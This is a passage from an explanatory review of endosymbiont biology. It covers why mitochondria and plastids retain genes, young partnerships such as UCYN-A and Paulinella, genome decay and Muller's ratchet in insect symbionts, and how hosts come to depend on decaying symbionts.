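Hydrophobicity cannot be an absolute barrier to import, since the proteins that enter through TIM22 are hydrophobic. It also cannot explain every gene that organelles have kept. The plastid genes *rbcL* and *atpB*, which Shi and colleagues moved to the nucleus of *Chlamydomonas*, code for proteins that are not embedded in a membrane. After the move, both proteins still reached the plastid, but in small amounts.

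A rival theory, called co-location for redox regulation (CoRR), is that organelles need certain genes nearby. Redox refers to the gain and loss of electrons. Respiration and photosynthesis both pass electrons along a chain of protein complexes in a membrane. If one complex is in short supply, electrons back up and can escape to oxygen, forming compounds that damage the cell. An organelle with its own genes for the chain can make more of whichever part it lacks. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* gives the example of a plant cell with about 100 plastids, one of which needs more of the complex photosystem I. If the genes were in the nucleus, the cell could only make more of it for all 100.

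CoRR explains why mitochondria and plastids have kept such similar genes, including those for their electron transport chains, although they descend from different bacteria. Mitochondria that no longer respire with oxygen tend to lose their genomes, which also fits the theory. The malaria parasite's plastid is harder to explain, because it no longer photosynthesizes but still has a genome. *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes*, an earlier statement of the theory, accepts that if the theory is right, some gene in such plastids must still need redox control.

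According to the same paper, it would count against CoRR if a core electron-transport gene that normally stays in the organelle worked from the nucleus without harming the organism. The *cox2* gene of legumes looks like a candidate. Its protein receives electrons as they enter the last complex of the respiratory chain, and soybean and cowpea rely on the nuclear copy alone, apparently without harm. But Adams and colleagues did not measure how well the plants grew, so a small harm is still possible.

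Another proposal is that genes may stay in an organelle when the cell has only one, because the cell would not survive the organelle bursting and releasing its DNA. This fits *Chlamydomonas*, which has a single plastid, but not malaria parasites and their relatives. Many of these have a single cluster of mitochondrial DNA per cell, yet their mitochondria have kept only three protein genes. Their ancestors may have moved genes when they had more mitochondria. Even so, the number of organelles can at most explain how fast genes leave, not why the same few genes stay in species after species.

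In 2022 Giannakis and colleagues compared several of these explanations. They used thousands of mitochondrial genomes and dozens of nuclear ones to find which features of a gene best predict whether it stays in the organelle, according to Veeraragavan and colleagues, from the same research group. Genes for hydrophobic proteins stayed more often, as did genes for proteins at the physical centre of their complex. The second result fits CoRR, because the supply of central proteins affects how the whole complex is assembled. The two features overlap, since many central proteins of the electron transport chain are also hydrophobic, but each seemed to improve the prediction. A model fitted to either mitochondria or plastids also predicted which genes the other type of organelle keeps.

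The share of the DNA letters G and C in a gene helped to predict which genes stay, as did the chemistry of the protein's amino acids. The group suggests that DNA rich in G and C is more stable in the harsh conditions inside a mitochondrion, but calls this speculative. Differences in genetic code did not improve the prediction, though they may still have stopped further transfers in animals, where they are an obstacle for most mitochondrial genes.

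*The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model of Features* (Johnston, 2024) extended the comparison to younger endosymbionts and found support for the same model. The simplest version of the import theory has trouble explaining this result, because some of these endosymbionts, which live in diatoms (single-celled algae with glassy shells), seem to import hardly any host proteins. The difficulty of importing hydrophobic proteins is therefore unlikely to be why these symbionts keep the genes for them. Perhaps hydrophobic proteins are more likely to perform functions that a symbiont cannot do without. Hydrophobicity predicts well which genes stay, but difficulty of import is probably only part of the reason.

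CoRR may also help to explain why some species keep more organelle genes than others. Veeraragavan and colleagues describe a model in which genes in the organelle respond faster to changes in demand but suffer more mutations. In the model, the faster response outweighs the extra mutations when demand is high and variable, but genes are better placed in the nucleus when demand is low and steady. A comparison across species broadly fits the model. Parasites that live inside other organisms have fewer organelle genes, while organisms that cannot move, or that live in deserts or tropical seas, tend to have more. The data are patchy, and mutation rates and mating systems matter too. Plants that pollinate themselves, for example, have often moved more genes to the nucleus.

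### Four younger partnerships

Mitochondria and plastids are too old to show whether gene transfer came before or after the partners became inseparable. Four younger partnerships, all in single-celled hosts, are more informative.

*Paulinella* is an amoeba with two photosynthetic bodies called chromatophores, which descend from a different cyanobacterium than plastids do. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains UCYN-A, also called the nitroplast, which fixes nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use. Diatoms of the genus *Epithemia* have nitrogen-fixing bodies called spheroid bodies or diazoplasts. *Angomonas deanei*, which lives in the guts of insects, belongs to the trypanosomatids, the group that includes the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Its bacterial endosymbiont supplies it with several nutrients.

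The figures below come mostly from Sørensen and colleagues. Those for *Epithemia* also draw on *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues, 2025) and *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence* (Elhai, 2026). Elhai's genome sizes include those of close relatives.

| Partnership | Age (million years) | Symbiont genome (million DNA letters) | Symbiont genes now working in the nucleus | Host proteins found in or on the symbiont |
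|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulinella* and its chromatophores | 90–140 | 1.0 | About 60 | Hundreds |
| *B. bigelowii* and UCYN-A | About 91 | 1.4 | None found | More than 350 |
| *Epithemia* and its spheroid bodies | 12–35 | 2.5–3.1 | None found | 6 |
| *Angomonas* and its endosymbiont | 40–120 | 0.8 | At least 1 | 7 |

The protein counts are minimums. In *Epithemia clementina*, for instance, researchers detected only 6.5 per cent of the proteins predicted from the host's genome. But they detected about as large a share of the symbiont's own proteins as researchers did in chromatophores and UCYN-A, so the gap between 6 and several hundred is probably real. It could be wider, because the six proteins may have crossed only the outermost membrane, which belongs to the host, without entering the bacterium.

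The chromatophore of *Paulinella* has lost about two thirds of its ancestor's genes. To find out where two small photosynthesis proteins were made, researchers gave *Paulinella* radioactive amino acids and blocked either the host's ribosomes or the bacterial type. The host's ribosomes made both proteins, which then joined others made in the chromatophore. The genes for both had moved from the chromatophore to the nucleus. Most of the imported proteins, however, come from the host's original genes, and some come from about 170 genes that the host acquired from other bacteria.

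Proteins enter the chromatophore by a different route from TOM and TIM. They seem to travel through the Golgi apparatus, where the cell sorts proteins for delivery. Imported proteins longer than 250 amino acids begin with a signal of about 200 amino acids, and in most cases an enzyme removes only the first 50 or so. Those shorter than 90 amino acids have no obvious signal. The imported proteins include enzymes that copy and repair DNA, so the host has gained some control over the chromatophore's replication.

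**UCYN-A.** Coale and colleagues reported in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) that UCYN-A imports proteins from its host and divides in coordination with it, and concluded that it is an organelle. About 62 per cent of the host proteins found there have a distinctive signal at the C-terminus, the end that a ribosome makes last. These proteins have therefore probably folded before the cell recognises the signal, which suggests another import mechanism. One imported protein replaces an enzyme that nearly all bacteria use to start building proteins but whose gene UCYN-A has lost.

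**The spheroid bodies of *Epithemia*.** Elhai finds that the diatom symbionts still have all the genes they need for copying DNA, reading genes and building proteins, and 24 of 27 genes for DNA repair, but they have lost photosynthesis and depend on the host for carbon. Of 1,779 genes that their free-living relatives share, 507 are missing from all six symbiont genomes that Elhai compared. In *E. clementina*, Frail and colleagues found broken and rearranged pieces of symbiont DNA in the nucleus, but none that worked. In the marine species *E. pelagica*, they found no symbiont DNA in the nucleus.

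*E. pelagica* cells usually have only one or two symbionts, according to *The genome sequences of the marine diatom Epithemia pelagica strain UHM3201*. Having so few to spare might explain the missing DNA. But *Paulinella* has gained about 60 working genes from its chromatophores despite having only two, so a small number of symbionts may slow gene transfer but evidently does not prevent it.

Each *Angomonas* cell has one endosymbiont, which divides just before the cell does. Three of the seven host proteins known to be found at the endosymbiont gather where it splits. One resembles the proteins that pinch mitochondria in two, and another resembles enzymes that cut bacterial cell walls. The host therefore probably controls the endosymbiont's division with a handful of proteins. The one gene known to have moved from the endosymbiont to the nucleus is not involved in this division, and its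 protein goes to a different compartment of the host cell.

### Does gene transfer make a partnership permanent?

UCYN-A shows that a symbiont can come to depend on host proteins without transferring any genes to the host. More than 350 host proteins enter it, some of them essential, and none of their genes appears to have come from UCYN-A. It needed a way to import proteins and a host with suitable genes. In *Paulinella*, too, transferred genes encode only a minority of the imported proteins.

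A transferred gene can replace the organelle's copy of an essential gene only if its protein can get back into the organelle, so some form of import must exist first. It need not be a system like TOM and TIM. Grain weevils produce a small antimicrobial protein, ColA, that enters their bacterial symbiont and helps control its growth and keep it in place. The weevils acquired this symbiont only about 20 million years ago, and it still has a large genome of 4.5 million letters. Weevils probably used ColA on earlier symbionts. If so, a host can have a way to control a new partner before that partner has lost many genes.

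Protein import alone does not make a partnership permanent. The single-celled predator *Rapaza viridis* steals chloroplasts from the algae it eats and keeps them temporarily. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Stolen chloroplasts maintained by host-made proteins offer clues to plant cell origins* (2026) reports that *Rapaza* makes proteins that enter the stolen chloroplasts and help keep them working. When researchers disrupted the genes for these proteins, the chloroplasts worked less well. *Rapaza* still has to replace its chloroplasts with new ones from its prey.

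Protein import has more lasting effects in a symbiont that passes from one host generation to the next. Once the host supplies a protein, the symbiont can lose its own gene for it without harm. If the gene is essential, the symbiont then needs a supply of the protein, which is much harder to find outside the host than a nutrient. Sørensen and colleagues similarly distinguish symbionts that receive only nutrients, which should in theory be able to live outside the host if they get the right ones, from UCYN-A and the chromatophore, which also need proteins.

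The host may be less dependent on the symbiont than the symbiont is on the host. *B. bigelowii* can lose UCYN-A and live without it in laboratory cultures that contain nitrogen compounds, and *E. pelagica* can lose its symbionts after long periods in nitrogen-rich medium. In the open ocean, where usable nitrogen is often scarce, losing UCYN-A would probably harm the alga much more.

Frail and colleagues conclude from *Epithemia* that a symbiont can become a lasting part of its host with very little genetic integration. *Epithemia* has passed down its spheroid bodies for millions of years while splitting into new species. The spheroid bodies may simply be young, and may import hundreds of proteins in another 60 million years. *Angomonas* makes that explanation less certain, because its partnership may be as old as that of UCYN-A but has only seven known host proteins and one transferred gene.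 Gene transfer is therefore not necessary for a lasting partnership. Where it happens, it makes it harder for the symbiont to leave, and it probably did so for mitochondria and plastids. However, their early history is too poorly known to show whether they could still live without their hosts when the first genes moved.

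## Genome decay in inherited bacteria

Insect symbionts have moved hardly any genes to their hosts' nuclei, but most symbionts have far fewer genes than their free-living ancestors had. Most of the missing genes stopped working and were then lost from the genome. A bacterium that has lost enough genes this way cannot live outside its host, even if the host never took over any of them.

### Why genes disappear

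Some of the genes that inherited bacteria lose are ones they no longer need. A bacterium inside an insect's cells has a steady supply of food and few rivals, so many genes that its ancestors needed are no longer useful. If a mutation breaks one of these genes, the bacterium does no worse than its neighbours, and the broken copy can spread. Deletions later remove the remains. In bacteria, deletions tend to remove more DNA than insertions add (deletion bias), so a genome shrinks unless selection preserves its contents or genes arrive from elsewhere. Free-living bacteria often pick up genes from other bacteria, but a symbiont that lives only in one line of hosts rarely can. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026, *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*) compared the genomes of two bacteria that planthoppers, a group of sap-feeding insects, have inherited for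 about 263 million years. They found many lost genes and no sign that either bacterium had gained one.

Symbionts also lose genes that would still do some good, and the main reason is genetic drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. This is usually much smaller than a head count. If a population's size changes over time, *N*ₑ is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. Suppose that a line of bacteria numbers 1 million for 19 generations, and then 100 in the twentieth, when a few cells pass into an egg. Its average size is about 950,000, but its effective size is only

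*N*ₑ = 20 / (19/1,000,000 + 1/100) ≈ 2,000.

The number of hosts matters more than the number of bacteria, because all the bacteria in one insect descend from the few in the egg and are nearly identical.

Selection can preserve a gene only if losing it does enough harm. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual rule that selection determines a gene's fate if *N*ₑ × *s* is greater than 1, and drift determines it if the product is less than 1. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the fraction of its fitness that a bacterium loses when it loses the gene. With an *N*ₑ of 2,000, chance mostly determines the fate of any gene whose loss would reduce fitness by less than 0.05 per cent. In a free-living population with an *N*ₑ of 100 million, selection could preserve a gene whose loss would do 50,000 times less harm.

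A higher mutation rate puts more genes at risk. If mutations break a gene at a rate μ per generation and losing it reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, the share of a very large population with a working copy settles at 1 − μ/*s*. When μ is greater than *s*, the share falls to zero, however large the population. Symbionts often lose DNA repair genes, which raises μ for all the others.

The host's diet also affects which genes are lost. Some aphids live in galls, swellings on a plant whose sap is probably richer in nutrients than usual, and their *Buchnera* have lost the genes for making some of those nutrients. Bennett and Moran point out that such a loss can confine the insects to plants that supply the nutrient. The aphids did not need the genes while their diet was rich, but they cannot get them back if it becomes poor.

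### Muller's ratchet

Slightly harmful mutations also build up in the genes that remain. In a clonal population, where each organism reproduces by copying itself, offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations and sometimes add new ones. If the population loses its least-mutated members, it cannot easily produce more like them, whereas two sexual parents with different mutations can have offspring with neither. The smallest number of mutations carried by any member therefore goes up by one. Biologists call this a click of Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, who described the process in 1964.

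Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, gave the process its standard mathematical form. When mutation and selection are in balance, the expected number of individuals in the least-mutated class is

*n*₀ = *N* exp(−*U*/*s*),

where

- *N* is the number of individuals in the population;
- *U* is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation;
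- *s* is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness;
- exp(−*U*/*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*U*/*s*.

The least-mutated class loses about a fraction *U* of its members each generation because their offspring have new mutations. It makes up for this by reproducing faster than the rest of the population. If the average individual has *m* more mutations than members of this class, the class has an advantage of about *sm*. Gains and losses balance when *sm* = *U*, so *m* = *U*/*s*. The number of extra mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. Its mean is *U*/*s*, so the share of individuals with no extra mutations is exp(−*U*/*s*).

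If *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the average individual has 5 more mutations than individuals in the best class, which makes up exp(−5), or about 0.67%, of the population. That is about 7 individuals in a population of 1,000 and about 67,000 in a population of 10 million.

The smaller population will soon lose its best class. Drift takes very roughly *n*₀ generations to eliminate a class of *n*₀ individuals, and selection takes about 1/*s* generations, here 50, to rebuild one. The seven individuals in the best class are therefore likely to die out before selection can restore their numbers. The class with one mutation, which had about 34 members, then becomes the best class and shrinks towards seven. The larger population is very unlikely to lose its best class, because drift would take very roughly 67,000 generations to eliminate it, far longer than 50.

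The loss of the best class is permanent because only a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one could restore it. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* treats such reversals as negligible in a long genome, which has far more places where a new mutation can occur than places where an earlier one can be corrected.

Haigh's formula gives the size of the best class, *n*₀, but not the speed of the ratchet. For classes of about 1 to 25 individuals, Haigh found that the average time between clicks was roughly proportional to *n*₀. This does not hold for larger classes, and *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (Neher and Shraiman, 2012) shows that the speed depends on *n*₀ × *s* instead. This product is about 0.13 in the small population, where clicks are frequent, and about 1,350 in the large one, where they are extremely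 rare. Neher and Shraiman also found that selection responds late, which makes the ratchet faster. When the best class shrinks by chance, the average fitness of the population falls only later, and until then the remaining members of the class gain no extra advantage.

*How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) gives a rule of thumb that the ratchet practically stops when (*U*/*s*)/ln(*NU*) is below about 0.5. The value is 1.09 for the small population and 0.36 for the large one.

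The formula also omits much of what happens in real symbionts. It assumes that every mutation does the same proportional harm, that no mutation is beneficial, that the population stays the same size and that its members never exchange DNA. It treats the bacteria as one population, although they live in separate hosts. It also treats *U* as fixed, although a genome that loses genes has fewer places where harmful mutations can occur. If *U* in the small population fell from 0.1 to 0.02, its best class would grow from 7 individuals to about 368. Genome reduction could therefore slow the ratchet, unless the loss of repair genes raised the mutation rate enough to cancel this effect.

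### From newcomer to 50,000 letters

Genome shrinkage over 200 million years can't be observed directly, but bacteria at different stages of the process are alive today. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* (Boyd, James and colleagues, 2024) uses the free-living bacterium *Sodalis praecaptivus* as a stand-in for the ancestor of several insect symbionts. *S. praecaptivus* is the starting point in the table. The other gene counts come from Martínez-Cano and colleagues, except the count for *Vidania*, which comes from Michalik and colleagues.

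| Bacterium | Host | Genome (DNA letters) | Working protein genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sodalis praecaptivus* | None (free-living) | About 4.7 million | 3,932 |
| *Sodalis pierantonius* | Rice weevil | About 4.5 million | About 2,309 |
| *Serratia symbiotica* | Cedar aphid | 1.76 million | 672 |
| *Buchnera aphidicola* | Cedar aphid | 422,000 | 362 |
| *Carsonella ruddii* | Psyllid (*Pachypsylla venusta*) | 160,000 | 182 |
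| *Nasuia deltocephalinicola* | Aster leafhopper | 112,000 | 137 |
| *Vidania fulgoroidea* | Planthopper (*Saccharosydne*) | 50,141 | 68 |

These bacteria belong to several different groups, so the table does not show a single line of descent. A smaller genome also does not always mean an older partnership.

The rice weevil's symbiont still has nearly as much DNA as its free-living relative, but 1,771 of its genes are broken. About 18 per cent of its genome consists of insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places. An insertion sequence breaks any gene it lands in, and the many identical copies can cause large stretches of DNA to be rearranged or deleted. Martínez-Cano and colleagues cite an estimate that the damage took only 28,000 years, but this relies on an assumed mutation rate and is hard to reconcile with the roughly 20 million years that grain weevils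 are thought to have had this symbiont.

*Serratia symbiotica* in the cedar aphid has lost its mobile DNA but still has some remains of old genes between its working ones. It has one working gene for every 2,600 letters of DNA, compared with one for every 1,200 in *Buchnera* from the same aphid. By the stage *Buchnera* has reached, the genome is much more stable, and lineages that separated more than 50 million years ago still have their genes in the same order. They continue to lose genes, however, and the *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid has a genome about a third smaller than that of the *Buchnera* in the pea aphid.

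*Carsonella* has a genome of about 160,000 letters, although earlier work had suggested that a cell needed at least 400,000. According to *The 160-kilobase genome of the bacterial endosymbiont Carsonella* (2006), the bacterium lacks many genes that biologists had considered essential for life. Its genes are short, and many overlap. Only 16.5 per cent of its letters are G or C, an extreme case of a common trend in symbionts. Mutations in bacteria usually turn G and C into A and T, and symbionts have less repair or selection to counter this.

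The smallest known bacterial genomes, outside organelles, belong to *Vidania*, one of the two symbionts that Michalik and colleagues studied in planthoppers. They collected 149 planthopper species and assembled 67 complete *Vidania* genomes. The smallest, from *Saccharosydne*, has 50,141 letters. Another, from *Malenia bosnica*, has 52,460 letters and only 62 protein genes with known functions. For comparison, the smallest artificial genome that lets a bacterium grow on its own in a rich medium has 531,000 letters.

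The ancestor of today's *Vidania* had at least 169 genes with known functions, 43 of them for making seven amino acids. The two smallest *Vidania* genomes have kept the genes for making only one, phenylalanine. Insects turn it into tyrosine, so these bacteria now do nearly the same job as *Nardonella* does in weevils. *Vidania* has only two to eight of the more than 30 genes that *Escherichia coli* uses to copy its DNA. The host probably supplies the missing proteins, but Michalik and colleagues have not yet shown this directly.

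The two tiny genomes have nearly the same genes, though they evolved separately in insect families whose lineages split about 263 million years ago. Random loss alone would be very unlikely to produce that similarity. In both lineages the planthoppers had also lost their other ancient symbiont, *Sulcia*, and had other bacteria with nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. *Malenia* belongs to a family whose young feed on fungi instead of sap. With a new diet or new bacteria, the insects would have needed much less from *Vidania*, and selection would no longer have preserved most of its genes. *Vidania* may have decayed because the other bacteria had arrived, or the insects may have acquired them because *Vidania* was failing, and the data cannot show which change came first.

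### *Hodgkinia*, one symbiont in many parts

In the cicada *Diceroprocta semicincta*, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* is a single bacterium whose genome has 144,000 letters and 169 protein genes. In some other cicadas, it has split into several lineages, each with its own cells and an incomplete genome. Together the lineages have the genes that their ancestor had, and they apparently exchange the products of those genes.

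This can begin without benefiting the cicada or the bacteria. If one *Hodgkinia* cell loses gene A and another loses gene B, neither loss does much harm as long as both live in the same insect and share what they make, so both lineages can spread. Once no cell has both genes, the cicada needs both lineages. Each can then lose any gene that the other still has, so the individual genomes shrink while the number the cicada must maintain increases.

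The cicada also has to get every lineage into every egg. If an egg receives 10 cells at random from two equally common lineages, it will lack one of them about one time in 500. With ten equally common lineages, an egg would need about 80 cells to keep the risk that low. Periodical cicadas (*Magicicada*) have some of the most fragmented *Hodgkinia*, and Michalik and colleagues suggest that this symbiosis may be unable to escape its own decay and could eventually drive the host extinct.

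### Drift or selection?

Biologists broadly agree that drift causes much of this decay, but they disagree about how much selection limits it and whether selection sometimes promotes it. Some symbionts have lasted for more than 200 million years, although Muller's ratchet, if unchecked, should have made them deteriorate until they and their hosts died out.

Allen, Light and colleagues (2009), in *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, argued that selection slows the ratchet as a partnership ages. They compared how fast a gene for part of the ribosome had changed in symbionts of different ages. In *Riesia*, which has lived in the lice of humans and other apes for 13 to 25 million years, the gene changed at a rate of 19 to 34 per cent per 50 million years. In partnerships about 100 million years old or more, the rate was only 1 to 2 per cent. Age accounted for 78 per cent of the variation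 in rate. They think each further mutation does more harm when a bacterium already has many, so selection against the worst-affected bacteria becomes stronger.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Allen and colleagues note that the younger symbionts may have smaller populations and so more drift, but no estimates of effective population size were available to check this. The pattern could also arise if fast-decaying symbionts tend to die out or be replaced, because those that reach 100 million years would then be mostly slow, even if none had ever slowed down. Dating errors could also matter. The rate is the number of changes divided by the length of time, so a partnership wrongly dated as too young will appear to change too fast. The study is good evidence that old symbionts change slowly, but much weaker evidence that selection slowed them.

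The bottleneck at each egg strengthens drift among the bacteria within a host, but it may also help selection by making hosts differ more from one another. One insect may inherit mostly good bacteria and another mostly bad ones, and insects with bad bacteria have fewer young. Selection among hosts can therefore remove mutations that selection among bacteria has missed, if they harm the insect enough.

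Boyd and colleagues had a better way to separate chance from selection. Feather lice of the genus *Columbicola*, which live on pigeons and doves and eat their feathers, have repeatedly acquired *Sodalis* bacteria from closely related free-living ancestors. The same process has therefore started many times under almost the same conditions. The team compared 34 of these symbiont lineages with *S. praecaptivus*.

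The symbiont lineages lost and kept many of the same genes, and 298 protein genes were intact in all of them. The lice's diet of feathers provides enough amino acids but too few B vitamins. All the symbionts had lost their complete pathways for making amino acids but kept the genes for making the B vitamins folate and biotin, so selection had evidently preserved what the lice needed.

Another 887 genes had survived in some lineages but not in others, and here chance mattered more. For example, *mutM* and *mutY* protect DNA from the same kind of damage. All but two of the symbionts had lost one of these genes, and none had lost both. If each lineage had an even chance of losing each gene independently, about a quarter should have lost both. In *E. coli*, losing both raises the mutation rate far more than losing one. Bacteria can therefore do without whichever gene happens to break first, but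 selection then preserves the other.

The early loss of one gene can affect many later losses. *Sodalis* has two enzymes that can feed electrons into its respiratory chain. One of them, Nuo, has 14 parts and also pumps protons across the membrane. The cell can use these protons to make ATP, its main energy carrier. The other enzyme, Ndh, is simpler and does not pump protons. Once one gene for Nuo breaks, the enzyme stops working, so its other genes are useless and can be lost too. Every symbiont that had lost Nuo still had Ndh, and those without Nuo also tended to lack the enzyme that uses the protons to make ATP. Lineages that began with almost the same genes ended up with different sets that do much the same work for the louse.

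Boyd and colleagues also found that, in the most altered genomes, a smaller share of the mutations in the remaining genes had changed the proteins those genes make. They take this as a sign that selection against harmful changes had become stronger. This is less convincing than the evidence from the gene pairs, because the share tends to be high when bacteria have separated only recently and selection has not had time to remove slightly harmful changes. It falls later even if selection is no stronger.

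Selection can also favour the loss of genes directly. Martínez-Cano and colleagues describe experiments in which some large deletions made the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* grow better. In the open ocean, where nutrients are scarce, the free-living bacterium *Pelagibacter ubique* has only 1,354 protein genes, probably because smaller genomes save resources. It has no broken genes, and typically only three DNA letters between neighbouring genes. The rice weevil's recently acquired symbiont, however, has 1,771 broken genes and mobile DNA throughout its genome, which does not seem to have been shaped by selection to save resources.

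The bacterium *Polynucleobacter necessarius* supports the view that population size affects genome decay. The strain that lives inside a single-celled pond organism has 1,279 protein-coding genes, compared with 2,088 in the free-living strain. Despite this loss, mobile DNA has not spread through its genome, which researchers attribute to a larger population than that of the weevil's symbiont. Drift therefore best explains the disordered genomes of the early stages. It explains the later stages less well, since most *Sulcia* and *Vidania* genomes have changed little in more than 200 million years, and the largest losses coincided with changes in the hosts' diets or in their other symbionts.

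### The earthworm symbiont that did not shrink

Inheritance alone does not necessarily cause genome decay. *Verminephrobacter* lives in the excretory organs of earthworms, which have passed it to their young for roughly 60 to 130 million years. The species found in the compost worm *Eisenia fetida* still has a genome of about 5.6 million letters, larger than that of *Sodalis praecaptivus*. *Verminephrobacter* also lacks the excess of A and T typical of decaying symbionts.

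The reason may be how it reaches the next generation. Earthworms are hermaphrodites, and young worms can receive bacteria from both parents. The bacteria enter the capsule in which the eggs develop and colonise the embryos there. Strains from two families of worms can meet in the capsule and may exchange DNA, an opportunity *Buchnera* lacks in an aphid's egg. *Extended genomes* notes that most bacteria that insects inherit pass only through eggs, whereas viruses in flies and plants commonly come from both parents.

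Even occasional gene exchange could make a large difference, because a bacterium can replace a damaged gene with a working copy from another strain. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* presents a model in which larger populations need less frequent exchange to stop the ratchet. Inheritance from two parents could help both by bringing strains together and by making their shared population larger.

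The earthworm is an imperfect comparison because *Verminephrobacter* lives outside its host's cells and must survive for a time in the capsule, outside the worm's organs. Selection may therefore preserve many genes that *Buchnera* does not need, whether the bacteria come from one parent or both. An inherited bacterium that lived inside cells and came from both parents would be a better test of whether mixing alone can prevent decay.

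## How hosts become unable to live without a symbiont

Aphids cannot breed without the bacterium *Buchnera*, even though a symbiont that keeps losing genes ought to become less useful to its host. Genome decay explains why a bacterium like *Buchnera* cannot leave its host, but not why the host depends on it. Bennett and Moran attribute the host's dependence to host compensation, the host adaptations that make up for functions a symbiont has lost. Hosts can also come to need a symbiont that never benefited them.

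### The rabbit hole as a loop

In the account that Bennett and Moran call an evolutionary rabbit hole, decay in the symbiont and compensation in the host drive each other.

1. A mutation damages one of the symbiont's functions. It spreads through genetic drift, or because it makes the bacterium multiply faster than others in the same host.
2. Hosts now do slightly worse. Those with a mutation that makes up for the damage have more offspring than the rest, so the compensation spreads.
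3. The symbiont no longer needs its own genes for that function. More of them break, and deletions remove them.
4. The host has to keep compensating. Meanwhile the symbiont goes on mutating, and another function fails.

Suppose a fault in the symbiont lowers the host's fitness from 1.00 to 0.95, and a change in a host gene brings it back to 0.99. The symbiont can then lose the rest of its genes for that function without lowering the host's fitness further. The host is only 1 per cent less fit than at the start, but it now relies on a gene of its own that it did not need before. If that gene failed, fitness could fall well below 0.95, because the symbiont no longer has even a damaged version of the function. Twenty such rounds, each lowering fitness by 1 per cent, would reduce it to about 0.82 (0.99^20).

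Compensation by hosts may also explain why obligate symbionts have much smaller genomes than bacteria that cause disease, even those that live only in hosts. Bennett and Moran point out that hosts do not evolve to support a pathogen, so the pathogen has to keep the genes it needs to support itself. This is suggestive, but pathogens also need genes to infect new hosts and survive their immune defences, and *Buchnera* can do without those genes.

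Mealybugs, another group of sap-feeding insects, give more direct evidence. Their symbionts have lost most of the genes for making a cell envelope, the membranes and wall that enclose a bacterium. The mealybug genome has genes for this work, which the insect's ancestors acquired from several other kinds of bacteria. These genes are especially active in the bacteriocytes, the cells that house the symbionts. In the citrus mealybug, one symbiont lives inside another. The outer one, *Tremblaya*, has even lost some of the genes it needs to build proteins, and it apparently uses products of the bacterium inside it.

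The mealybug now does work that its symbionts' ancestors did for themselves, but that alone does not show that the steps of the loop happened in the order Bennett and Moran propose. The symbionts may have lost these functions first and the insects then compensated, or the insects may already have had the genes, which would have made the symbionts' own copies redundant.

### What compensation has done to aphids

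An aphid embryo sets aside the cells that will house *Buchnera* before any bacteria reach them. If the bacteria fail to arrive, development usually stalls, and extra nutrients do not remove the need for them. Bennett and Moran attribute this need to mutations that aphids have accumulated over 150 million years. Nearly every aphid that left descendants in that time carried *Buchnera*, so a mutation that was harmless with the bacterium present could spread even if it would have killed an aphid without it.

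Aphids also lack many of the genes that other insects use against bacteria like *Buchnera*. They have no working IMD pathway, a chain of signals that sets off an immune response, and they lack some of the proteins that recognise bacterial cell walls and some that kill bacteria. *Buchnera* cells trigger the IMD pathway in other insects, so an aphid with a full set of defences might attack its own symbiont. Aphids are susceptible to bacterial infections, seemingly because of these losses. They seem to have lost the genes while adapting to *Buchnera*, but the losses may have come first and made the partnership possible. Genomes from related insects with different symbionts could show which came first.

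*Buchnera* itself does some of the compensating. Its proteins have accumulated mutations that make them less stable, and it produces large amounts of chaperones to help them fold. It constantly makes one of these, GroEL, in amounts that *E. coli* reaches only under extreme heat. This uses energy and leaves little spare capacity for further stress. Only a few *Buchnera* genes still respond to heat.

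Heat that an aphid survives can therefore kill most of its *Buchnera*. Among pea aphids living in steady cool conditions, a mutation has spread that disables one of the bacterium's remaining heat responses and makes it even more sensitive. Carpenter ants are similarly limited by the heat sensitivity of their symbiont, *Blochmannia*. *Buchnera*'s loss of genes for making certain nutrients also narrows the aphid's diet.

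A narrower range can reduce the number of hosts, which strengthens drift and speeds up decay. Bennett and Moran expect speciation to have a similar effect. Two separated populations evolve different compensations, which may not work with the other population's symbiont or genes. If the two can no longer interbreed, each is smaller than the original population, so drift in its symbionts becomes stronger.

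This part of the account is mostly prediction. A fair test would compare how fast new species form in insects with and without obligate symbionts, but biologists do not know enough about these groups' family trees or how many species they contain. There are more than 20,000 species of leafhoppers and 13,000 of planthoppers, so in groups like these new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out, despite the decay.

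### Selfish mutations in the symbiont

Some harmful mutations spread by drift, but others spread because they help the symbiont at the host's expense. Biologists call these mutations selfish. The clearest examples come from bacteria that pass only through eggs and so gain nothing from a male host. *Extended genomes* notes that selection favours such bacteria if they increase the number of infected daughters. Many strains of *Wolbachia* and some other inherited bacteria bias their hosts' reproduction towards infected females, at the expense of males.

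Selection among hosts works against selfish mutations. A model by Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, gives a condition for which side wins. Selection among hosts prevails, and the symbiont evolves to help its host, when

*Nα* > *β*(2*Nm* + *K*),

where

- *N* is the number of hosts;
- *K* is the number of symbionts in each host;
- *α* is the proportional gain in host fitness from one more helpful mutation in the symbiont;
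- *β* is the disadvantage of that mutation when symbionts compete within a host;
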